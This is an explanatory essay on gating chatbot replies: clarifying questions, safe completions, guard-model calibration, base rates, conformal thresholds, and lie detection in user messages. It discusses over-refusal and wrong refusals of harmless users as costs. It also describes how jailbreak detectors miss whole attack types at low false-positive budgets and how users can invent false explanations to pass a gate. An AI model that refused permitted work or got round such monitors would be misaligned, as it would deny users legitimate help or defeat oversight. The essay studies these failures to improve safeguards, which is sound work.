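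A violation score can also be middling because people send the same message for different purposes. If half the people who send a certain message want to get into their own locked phone and half want to get into someone else's, a calibrated classifier should give it 0.5, and more training won't change that. Refusing would deny help to people locked out of their own phones, while a full answer would help the others do harm. The chatbot can instead ask what the user means, or give only the part of the answer that is correct and safe whichever they mean.

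A middling score can also occur because the classifier's training data didn't cover the subject, or because the model hasn't learned the answer. The user can't help with either, so asking a question is useful only when the user has the missing fact.

### When a question pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −1, and a refusal scores 0, while asking a question first deducts 0.1 for inconveniencing the user. Let p be the probability of the most likely reading, and assume that the model answers correctly once it knows what the user means. Answering at once has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Asking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Answering at once scores higher only when p is above 0.95, so the chatbot should ask unless one reading is more than 95% likely.

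If a request has a 60% chance of meaning one thing and a 40% chance of meaning another, answering scores 0.2, refusing scores 0 and asking scores 0.9. A gate that could only answer or refuse would answer, because 0.2 is higher than 0, and it would misread 40% of such requests.

The 95% depends heavily on how bad a misreading is. If k is the gap in value between a right answer and a wrong one, asking pays when (1 − p) × k is greater than 0.1. In the example k is 2, but it can be much smaller or larger:

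| What happens after a misreading | k | Ask unless one reading is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices and corrects it in the next message | 0.2 | 50% |
| The user leaves with a wrong answer | 2 | 95% |
| The chatbot deletes the wrong files | 20 | 99.5% |

The last row resembles an example in the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). In the example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To prevent this, the Model Spec instructs models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

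The user may also ignore the question or give a useless reply. If only half of users reply usefully, asking has half the benefit but the same downside, so the limit in the middle row falls from 95% to 90%.

A chatbot can sometimes avoid the extra exchange of a clarifying question by answering every reading of a request at once. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible readings of a request with an answer to each. The training reward rises with the number of valid answers covered when a request is ambiguous, and falls if the model invents extra readings of a clear one. The trained models covered more valid answers than the baselines. For the bridge, "1932 for trains, 1934 for cars" is better than a question. The method is less suitable for long answers, and it fails when one reading is harmful, because the list would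 include the harmful answer.

### How often models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) asked language models outright whether a question was ambiguous, and separately looked at how they answered it. The models often recognised the ambiguity but rarely revealed it unless asked. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask a question or say they needed more information, whether or not the request was ambiguous. This matters because many commercial chatbots look things up before they answer.

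The study attributes the problem to training that rewards only accurate answers, much as Kalai and colleagues explain guessing. Researchers have tried several remedies. One, which *Let Me Clarify* (2026) credits to Zhang and colleagues, simulates conversations with artificial users and scores each candidate question by the accuracy of the final answer. The model then trains on pairs of better and worse choices, so that it learns to ask only when a question improves the answer. Even so, *Let Me Clarify* describes clarifying questions as rare in practice.

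Human builders seldom asked directly about an ambiguous phrase in the building tasks examined in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025). One builder heard "the same thing", went ahead without checking, and then found that a lot of work had to be mirrored. A language model given another unclear phrase, "the previous one", asked which of its two possible meanings was right. A chatbot that asks as rarely as people do may therefore not ask often enough.

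### A gate on missing information

A developer could use a gate to control when the model asks a question, without changing the model itself. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built such a gate from probes that detect missing information. They used maths problems that lack a quantity, passages that lack the answer, and questions that nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

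The probes carried over well between datasets with the same kind of gap, with an AUROC of 0.77–0.97 between two sets of maths problems and 0.77–0.90 between two sets of passages. Results between different kinds of gap varied with the model and the layer the probe read.

In the first test, the gate replaced the model's answer with a fixed statement of abstention whenever the probe's calibrated score passed a threshold. Half of the 2,368 questions were unanswerable, and each probe had trained only on other kinds of question than the one it was judging. The right behaviour was to abstain on unanswerable questions and answer the rest correctly:

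| Model | Threshold | Unanswerable questions withheld | Answerable questions withheld | Answerable questions answered correctly | Right behaviour overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 88.8% | 72.6% | 26.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 86.1% | 64.3% | 31.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.9 | 78.1% | 47.5% | 42.4% | 60.3% |
| Granite 4.1-8B | 0.1 | 84.1% | 73.0% | 25.4% | 54.8% |
| Granite 4.1-8B | 0.5 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 32.5% | 52.6% |
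| Granite 4.1-8B | 0.9 | 38.3% | 23.7% | 49.9% | 44.1% |

Without a gate, both models behaved correctly only 37.8% of the time. The gate improved on that, but at a threshold of 0.5 it withheld Qwen's answers to 64% of answerable questions. With a one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate, Qwen behaved correctly 63.6% of the time and Granite 61.1%, and none of the nine thresholds tried matched those results. Raising the threshold helps Qwen but hurts Granite, so the two models need opposite adjustments.

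Most of the trouble came from using one threshold for every kind of question. For these two models, the gate stopped 94–99% of the maths problems and none of the questions in one passage set. Within a single dataset, the probe usually still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones. Separate thresholds might therefore have worked much better, but the developer would need labelled examples of each kind of question to set them.

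### When the gate can ask

The second test is closer to the real situations in which a model should ask a question. Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one fact at a time. When the gate detects that something is missing, it prompts the model to ask one question, and a simulated user replies with a fact from the script.

In one conversation, the user wanted to know how much money a muffin sale would raise. The probe scored the first two turns at 0.995 and 0.79, so Qwen asked how many muffins were on each tray and what they cost. The third turn scored 0.35, so Qwen answered $144. The user then mentioned donating a quarter of the muffins, and Qwen corrected the answer to $108.

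Probes trained on single questions failed here. They would have stopped the questions one or two turns too early in most conversations. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but so did a simple classifier that looked only at which words the user had typed. With the new probes and a threshold of 0.5, these shares of the conversations ended with a correct result:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1-8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
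|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Gate with the probe | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate that knows when facts are missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gate that asks as often, at random times | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| No gate, but a recap before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe's timing was fairly good. Between 12% and 26% of its interventions were unnecessary because the user had already said enough, compared with 42–46% for random timing. It failed to intervene on 10–32% of the turns where information was missing. But the gate clearly helped only Granite and Gemma, and it made Qwen worse. Repeating everything the user had said, just before the final answer, worked at least as well for all four models and required no questions.

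Better detection would have made little difference, since even a gate with perfect knowledge gained at most 8 points over the probe. The main reason is that answering too early did little harm, meaning k was small. As in the muffin conversation, the models usually revised their answer when the next fact arrived, so conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as the others.

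Kamiński and colleagues also tried calculating the threshold from two penalties, 0.1 for an extra exchange and a further 0.7 for a needless question. Their formula implies that asking when a fact is missing is worth 0.9 more than answering, which greatly overstates the benefit of asking if the model can correct itself later. For three of the models, this gate was no better than the one with a threshold of 0.5, and the results were within about 2 points of each other. For Gemma, it cut the success rate from 58.4% to 40.7%.

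The quality of the questions mattered too. In 62–77% of the conversations with the probe's gate, the model asked at least one thing that the user had no answer to. A gate that kept the model asking until the user had nothing left to add did better than the probe's gate for every model, reaching 91.5% for Ministral, although it required knowing the script's length.

All four models are small, and the simulated user never misunderstood a question. Larger models may ask better questions and make more use of the replies. The result is still evidence against asking in ordinary conversation, where the user can correct a misreading. It is much weaker evidence against asking when a chatbot books flights or deletes files, since a later message can't always undo those actions.

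### Safe completions

Answering in part needs no reply from the user. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers with a method it calls safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to either answer or refuse each request, which made them sensitive to wording. They asked OpenAI's o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It fully answered the version that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

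Safe-completion training judges the harm in the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1, and uses the product as the reward:

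reward = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. The old method would have allowed only the first two choices.

Multiplying the scores also permits a trade-off that a strict limit would not. If a slightly more detailed reply had h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, its reward would be 0.63, and training would favour it. Yuan and colleagues reserve intermediate safety scores for borderline violations of low severity, so this shouldn't happen with serious harm, though that depends largely on the grader recognising it.

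OpenAI changed its written policy to match. The policy on crime used to prohibit anything close to advice or instructions, but it now prohibits replies that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so a model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars. A user's stated intent can still restrict what the model may say. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give to anyone else.

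### Evidence for partial answers

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. A reasoning model graded the replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made replies safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. GPT-5 had a higher share of safe replies than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

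The unsafe replies that remained were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is a more capable model generally, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. On malicious requests, the controlled model gained more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a point by adding advice to its refusals, without helping with the request itself.

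A test with human reviewers avoids this problem. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This is good evidence that a partial answer is usually better than a refusal, but it can't show whether asking a question would have been even better, because none of the three kinds of reply is a question.

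Some researchers want better explanations without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's refusals but steers their content towards reasons and constructive alternatives. This suits a developer who trusts the model's decisions about what to refuse and only dislikes how it explains them.

### OpenAI's later rules

The Model Spec of October 2025 gives "refusal or safe completion" as the two possible responses to forbidden categories of request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

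OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, summarises the new guidance on unclear requests as telling the model to cover the possible meanings if it can, and otherwise to seek clarification or offer safer alternatives.

The new examples fit the arithmetic quite well, although the rules contain no numbers. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model should ask one question and place the order if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask, because the earlier instruction almost certainly doesn't apply.

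These rules describe what OpenAI wants, but the company says its current models do not yet fully reflect them (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

### False explanations, tired users and silent omissions

A question gives a dishonest user the chance to invent a good reason. Suppose 2% of the people who send a message mean harm. When the chatbot asks why they want to know, 95% of the harmless users give a convincing explanation, and so do 90% of the others. The chance that a user with a convincing explanation means harm is then

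0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.019.

The question has lowered the probability only from 2% to 1.9%. If the threshold is 1%, the gate should still refuse, so the question has inconvenienced people without changing the decision. Whether a gate could tell true explanations from false ones is a separate problem of scoring deception.

Defenders of asking can reply that this objection applies only to questions about motive. The answer to "Which two cleaning products do you have?" determines what a useful safety warning should contain, and a liar gains little from answering falsely. Defenders can also point to safe completions, since a false explanation gets a user no extra detail if the model gives everyone the same general answer. This seems the better approach for dangerous subjects, but a professional with a true explanation gets no extra detail either.

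Users may also tire of questions, so a fixed penalty of 0.1 is probably too low for the fourth one in a row. In the conversations of Kamiński and colleagues, the gate added between 0.5 and 1.1 user messages on average. If each added message carries a penalty of 0.1, and a wrong result scores 2 less than a right one, Granite and Gemma still gain about 0.08 per conversation. Ministral's small gain disappears, and Qwen's loss grows.

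The chatbot can reduce this burden by asking at most once and then stating its assumption. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's new rules. When helping a user compare job offers, the model may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets the user correct it. The user then only has to read the assumption and, if it is wrong, send one message to correct it.

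Users may mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Someone who asks how to store a hazardous chemical and gets five precautions will reasonably assume the list is complete. If the model left out a sixth because it came too close to forbidden detail, the user may be less safe than after a refusal, which would at least have sent them to another source. Falling back to a weaker model carries a similar risk if the user doesn't know about the switch.

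The obvious remedy is for the model to say what it has left out. Under OpenAI's rules of October 2025, a model should be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. GPT-5 did this in the firework example, naming the details it would not give and referring the user to the manufacturer's data and the relevant safety standards. Such a statement usually tells a malicious user nothing new about what to look for elsewhere, because they asked for those details in the first place.

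The training reward may not reliably teach the model to disclose what it leaves out. It gives credit for transparent refusals, but the graders see only the request and the final reply. If the model lists five of six precautions without saying that one is missing, a grader could miss the omission and give the reply full marks for helpfulness. To test for this, developers could compare partial answers with complete ones written by experts and count how often the model fails to mention a gap.

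## Can the scores be read as probabilities?

Elkan's cost rule works only with true probabilities. A gate with badly calibrated scores will refuse too many messages or too few, and the developer may never notice. Researchers have therefore tested the calibration of many guard models on messages with known labels.

### Guard models on public test sets

A guard model usually writes a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", instead of a number. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, recovered a score from the values, z, that the model computes for the two words before it picks one:

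p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

They measured expected calibration error using the probability of the chosen verdict as the model's confidence, so a score of 0.1 for "unsafe" counts as 90% confidence in "safe".

A study tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, but were right less often than that. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest for WildGuard on users' prompts (14.4%) and for MD-Judge on chatbots' replies (11.4%). The other averages ranged from 16% to 29%. The gap also varied widely between datasets. For Llama-Guard, it was 9% on a moderation set from OpenAI and 68% on a set of harmful requests.

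It also depended on which chatbot had written the replies. These are some of the calibration errors on replies to jailbreak attempts:

| Guard model | Replies by Llama 2 | Qwen | Solar | Koala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 10.5% | 23.0% | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 27.4% | 17.1% | 31.0% | 36.5% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 12.8% | 3.0% | 30.1% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 17.0% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 37.3% |

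Llama-Guard was trained on replies by Llama models, which may explain its low error on Llama 2. But the last two guards were trained on replies from a wider range of chatbots, and their errors vary too. A developer who replaces the chatbot can keep the same external guard model, but its calibration will probably change.

The score for a reply depends partly on the request. Liu and colleagues replaced every reply with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama-Guard2 gave these blank replies an average 63% chance of being safe after safe requests and 21.5% after unsafe ones.

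These results are from 2024. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ten moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The six general-purpose language models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. The four dedicated guard models did better, with errors from 0.076 to 0.178, but some had trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks. Without those cases, their average error was 0.13.

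A model with low calibration error can still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors among the general-purpose models but missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these ratings were better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities but less useful for identifying wrong verdicts.

Among newer guard models, too, better ranking does not guarantee better calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) found that Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its calibration error was 0.138. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, ranked items slightly less well and had an error of 0.0875. That error is lower than most of the 2024 results, but an average gap of about nine percentage points gives little reason to trust that a score of 0.01 means a 1% chance.

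Thresholds can be harder to set for guard models that reason before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such model's scores were practically 0 or 1, because its reasoning had usually determined the verdict before it chose between "safe" and "unsafe". This left almost no room to adjust the threshold, and when false alarms were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

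None of these studies tests a commercial moderation service, so they provide no evidence that a Mistral score of 0.1 for sexual content means a 10% chance that the message contains it. Liu and colleagues left such services out because the services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

### What 0.9 means when violations are rare

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead if the developer calibrated it on a mix of messages unlike live traffic. Test sets often contain about as many harmful messages as harmless ones, whereas perhaps one in 10,000 live messages is harmful.

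Suppose a guard model is calibrated on a half-and-half test set and gives a message 0.9. Of the test messages with that score, nine are harmful for every harmless one. Since the test set has equal numbers of both, a harmful message is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. In live traffic there is one harmful message for every 9,999 harmless ones, so the odds that the message is harmful are

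9 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09%. The user is almost certainly harmless, despite the 0.9.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) expresses the same correction as a shift in the logit. When positive cases go from half the data to one in 10,000, the developer subtracts 9.21 from every logit.

With the correction, the threshold of 0.01 from the earlier example becomes a score of 0.99 on the half-and-half scale. A developer who entered 0.01 directly would refuse messages with about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

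The correction assumes that the test set and live traffic differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless messages. Test sets may contain unusually tricky harmless questions, in which case the probability that a live message scored at 0.9 is harmful is higher than 0.09%. Live traffic may also contain odd but harmless messages that the test set lacks, which would make the true probability lower.

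### How many alarms are right

The base rate, or the share of messages that have the fault, also determines how many of a gate's alarms are right. Suppose a gate catches 95% of violations and stops 0.05% of harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 is a violation, a million messages contain 100 violations. The gate catches 95 of them and also stops about 500 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so 95 of its 595 alarms, or 16%, are right.

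| Violations in traffic | Violations caught per million messages | Harmless messages stopped | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |

The gate is equally good in every row. When one message in 10,000 is a violation, catching every violation would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 28%.

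A gate that is wrong in 84% of its alarms may still be worth having. With the earlier losses of 1 for a wrong refusal and 99 for a miss, stopping the 95 violations avoids a loss of 9,405, while the 500 wrong refusals add a loss of 500. But the 16% of alarms that are correct is an average, and messages just above the threshold are probably much less likely to be violations than those scored near 1. To judge whether the threshold is in the right place, the developer needs to know what share of the messages near it are violations.

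A low base rate also makes calibration error a poor measure of safety. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) proves that m missed attacks among N messages add at most m/N to the error, however confident the detector was that they were safe. One detector had an error of 0.062 on a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A program that gave every document a score of 0 would catch no attacks, yet its error would be only slightly higher, at 60/838, or 0.072. In traffic with one violation in 10,000, its error would be 0.0001.

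Biswas proposes calculating the error on attacks alone, which was 0.907 for this detector. This reveals the misses but doesn't test calibration. If 1% of messages were attacks, a gate that gave every message a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, but its error on attacks alone would be 0.99. The miss rate at the chosen threshold is easier to interpret.

### Repairs that stretch or shift the scores

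The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number, T, chosen to fit labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5. Hu found that the best T for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Gemma-2-9B's was 6.2, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.68. Fitting T reduced the models' calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

The same method helped much less in Liu and colleagues' tests. Llama-Guard's average error on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The two studies used different models and also chose their data differently. Hu fitted T on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. Their approach is closer to what a developer does when calibrating a gate before releasing it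 to the public.

Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order and leaves verdicts unchanged at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change them at other thresholds. With a temperature of 6.2, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.32, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 would start to block messages it used to pass. The developer has to set the threshold again after any such recalibration.

Dividing logits can't correct for the base rate, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. The developer also has to subtract the 9.21. With both corrections applied to Gemma-2-9B, a message reaches a 1% chance of being a violation only if its original score is less than a trillionth below 1. The fitted T shouldn't be trusted at such extremes, but the correction is in the right direction. Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items in Hu's test, and with so many false alarms, its scores can rarely be strong enough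 evidence that a message is the one in 10,000 that breaks the rules.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard model an empty message, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as a bias to remove. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199. This raises a message's "unsafe" score from 0.01 to 0.67.

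As one would expect from such a large shift, WildGuard's calibration error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on the set of harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set. The method helped slightly for guards with a weaker preference. Llama-Guard's average error on prompts, for example, fell from 28.5% to 25.8%. The method generally did worse on replies. It assumes that an empty message should score 0.5, but an empty message is harmless, so a guard is right to score it as safe.

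Isotonic regression can correct a score that is too high in one range and too low in another, which a single T cannot. It sorts labelled examples by score and finds the share of violations at each level, merging neighbouring levels wherever a higher score would otherwise mean a lower probability. If 3% of the messages scored around 0.4 are violations but only 2% of an equal number scored around 0.5, both groups get 2.5%. But isotonic regression estimates many values instead of one, so it needs more labelled violations. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 labelled messages contains one violation on average.

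### Calibration by group

All of these repairs convert a given score into the same probability, whatever the question. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* that the resulting probabilities can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of question.

For example, a chatbot might give 1,000 answers a hallucination score of 0.3. If 160 of the 800 answers about geography are wrong (20%) and 140 of the 200 about case law are wrong (70%), then 300 of the 1,000 are wrong overall, and the score is perfectly calibrated. But a gate that checks only answers scoring above 0.5 would pass all 200 answers about case law.

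Calibrating each subject separately doesn't account for answers that belong to several groups at once, such as case law, Spanish and long replies. Multicalibration, which Valentin and colleagues use, handles these overlapping groups. It repeatedly finds a group and a range of scores where the predicted and actual error rates differ, and adjusts those scores until no large gap remains. Unlike temperature scaling, it can reorder answers, for example by moving one about case law above one about geography that had the same score.

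The method can protect only the groups that the developer has thought of and has labelled examples for. Public tests offer little help. Hu's benchmark contains only single-turn items in English and does not break down errors by group or dialect, so a gate could pass it and still score speakers of one dialect far too high.

Some differences between messages are too fine for any grouping to capture. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), guard models give different scores to paraphrases. Rewording a polite expression of agreement changed Llama Guard 3's safety score by as much as 0.93. Recalibration can't fix this, because it uses only the scores, not the meaning of the sentences. Training the guard to treat paraphrases alike made its scores steadier and improved calibration.

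### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods promise an error rate instead of a probability. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies one to classifiers of emails. The developer collects n legitimate messages and scores them. For each new message, the gate computes

p-value = (1 + number of collected scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and flags the message if this is no more than α, the false-positive rate that the developer will accept. If the new legitimate messages come from the same source as the collected ones, the gate will flag at most a share α of them on average. The scores themselves don't have to be calibrated.

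With n legitimate messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 of them. With fewer, the gate could never flag anything. That many legitimate messages are easy to find.

The guarantee weakens when the traffic changes. If the probability of any set of harmless messages changes by at most ε, the limit on wrong refusals becomes α + ε. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic is now of a kind that the collection lacked, perhaps because a chemistry exam is coming up. The guaranteed limit rises from 0.05% to 1.05%, or from 500 wrong refusals per million harmless messages to 10,500. This is the worst case, but the method can't rule it out. *ConformalGuard* says that monitoring can give warning of a change but doesn't restore the guarantee.

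New labels help to a limited extent. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested several repairs on models that accept or decline requests, with a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. In one test, only the share of out-of-scope requests changed, to 30%. Reweighting the old examples by the known new proportions kept 93.5% of accepted decisions correct, at 45.5% coverage. When the proportions had to be estimated, accuracy fell to 86.7%.

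A change in the errors themselves was harder to repair. When 5% of the confident correct decisions became errors, recalibrating on new labels kept accuracy at 91.3%. At 10%, the procedure could no longer certify any threshold, so the models declined everything, which is safe but makes a chatbot useless.

### Why a refusal budget needs less

Developers who set thresholds from a refusal budget can reply that they don't need to read the scores as probabilities, because a budget depends only on the order of the scores, and correcting for the base rate doesn't change that order. Lek and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that also supports this approach. If a score is the true ratio of how likely a text is among harmful messages to how likely it is among harmless ones, then no other test catches more violations at the same false-positive rate, whatever the base rate.

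The reply is correct, but a detector with a good AUROC can still exceed its false-positive budget. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. Each threshold was set to allow 5% false positives on a tidy collection of instructions, then tested on real users' prompts. One detector, MTK, wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model. A budget is therefore reliable only to the extent that the sample used to set the threshold resembles real traffic. Anthropic used real ChatGPT conversations for its budget, which avoids the worst of this problem.

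When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real prompts, false positives returned to about 5%, but the detectors missed entire types of attack. For one type, MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks on Llama-2 despite an AUROC of 0.942, and 0.2% on Llama-3 despite an AUROC of 0.918.

Suppose every attack of one type gets the same score, which is higher than the scores of 94% of harmless messages. The AUROC is then 0.94. If the gate is allowed to flag 5% of harmless messages, the threshold lies above the other 95%, so the gate catches none of the attacks. If it is allowed to flag 7%, it catches all of them. MTK behaved much like this on Llama-2, where raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share of attacks caught from 11.4% to 100%.

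At a budget of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. These were research detectors on small models, so commercial gates may do much better. But the attacks were published ones, not adapted to the detectors, and a budget of 1% is twenty times as large as 0.05%. To catch violations within a budget, a score must rank them above the most suspicious-looking harmless messages, whereas AUROC mostly measures how they rank against the other harmless messages.

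Defenders of the cost rule also argue that a budget gives no reason to change the threshold when the danger changes. If violations become ten times as common, the messages just below the threshold become about ten times as likely to be harmful. The cost rule would then block more of them, while a fixed budget would still let them through. Probabilities also matter when the gate has to choose between several actions, because whether a cross-check or a question is worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is.

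To apply the cost rule, a developer only has to know the score at which the true probability crosses the threshold. They could look for the score at which one message in 100 is a violation and ignore the rest of the scale. But reviewers need enough real violations to estimate that rate, whereas a budget can be set using only harmless messages, which make up nearly all of the traffic.

Whether calibration is practical therefore depends largely on how common the fault is. For weapons requests, a budget is more practical, because few developers will have enough violations to calibrate near a probability of 1%. Hallucinations are common enough to calibrate. If a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong, 1,000 checked answers contain about 200 errors, which is enough to fit a temperature and to look at a few subjects separately.

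### What live traffic would have to show

Developers could settle much of this by labelling a sample of their own traffic. To check calibration, reviewers who can't see the scores would label messages from every score range, with extra samples near the threshold. Developers would then weight each range by its real share of traffic. To check a budget, they would count the harmless messages the gate stops and the violations of each kind it catches. Developers should repeat both checks for each language and subject, and again after any change to the guard or the chatbot.

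The share of alarms that are correct is the easiest figure to obtain. In the example above, the gate raises 595 alarms per million messages, and 16% of them are correct. Labelling a random sample of 400 alarms would be enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

Misses are much harder to count. The same gate passes about 999,400 messages, 5 of which are violations. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate among passed messages is no higher than this, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 of them and find no violations. Developers will have to use a second classifier to find likely misses, or plant known violations in the traffic, which tests the gate only on the kinds of violation someone thought to plant.

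Labelling errors can also outnumber real violations. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless message in 1,000 as a violation, a million messages will produce about 1,000 false violations and at most 100 real ones. Such mistakes are plausible. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had called harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of usable harm. Reviewers would need to recheck every supposed violation before anyone used the numbers to set a threshold.

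## Can deception be scored?

A reviewer can label a rule violation by comparing the message with written rules, but labeling a lie also requires knowing what the speaker believed. A user's beliefs are harder to determine than a model's, because a developer can ask a model the same question again and read its internal activations.

### Lies in users' messages

People detect lies only slightly better than chance. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, cite an accuracy of about 54% from work by Bond and DePaulo in 2006. They then tested language models on three sets of human statements, each about half lies. The first has 121 clips from court trials, where a guilty verdict counts as proof of lying. The second has 320 clips of volunteers who truthfully or falsely describe people they like or dislike. The third has 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them invented by paid writers.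 These are the models' accuracies when they saw only the words:

| | Trials | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the task | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on the task | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |

The results for reviews probably overstate how well models detect deception. Of the ten reviews most similar to a given fake, about seven were also fake, so a model can learn the style of that batch without learning much about lying. In the court trials, a model that matches the court's judgment will score well even when the court was wrong.

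The descriptions are closest to what a chatbot faces, because nobody can check them. Suppose 5% of the users who say they are nurses are lying, and a scorer correctly classifies 56% of the liars and 56% of the honest users. A flag then raises the chance that a user is lying from 5% to only 6.3%.

The models' explanations suggest that they do badly because they tend to treat vagueness as a sign of lying and detail as a sign of truth. Llama cited vagueness for 16 of the descriptions, called all 16 lies, and was wrong about 11. In a sample of reviews, it trusted 19 because they were specific, but 7 of those were fake. A gate that scored messages this way could block a nurse who types one short line and pass a false message that includes an invented ward number.

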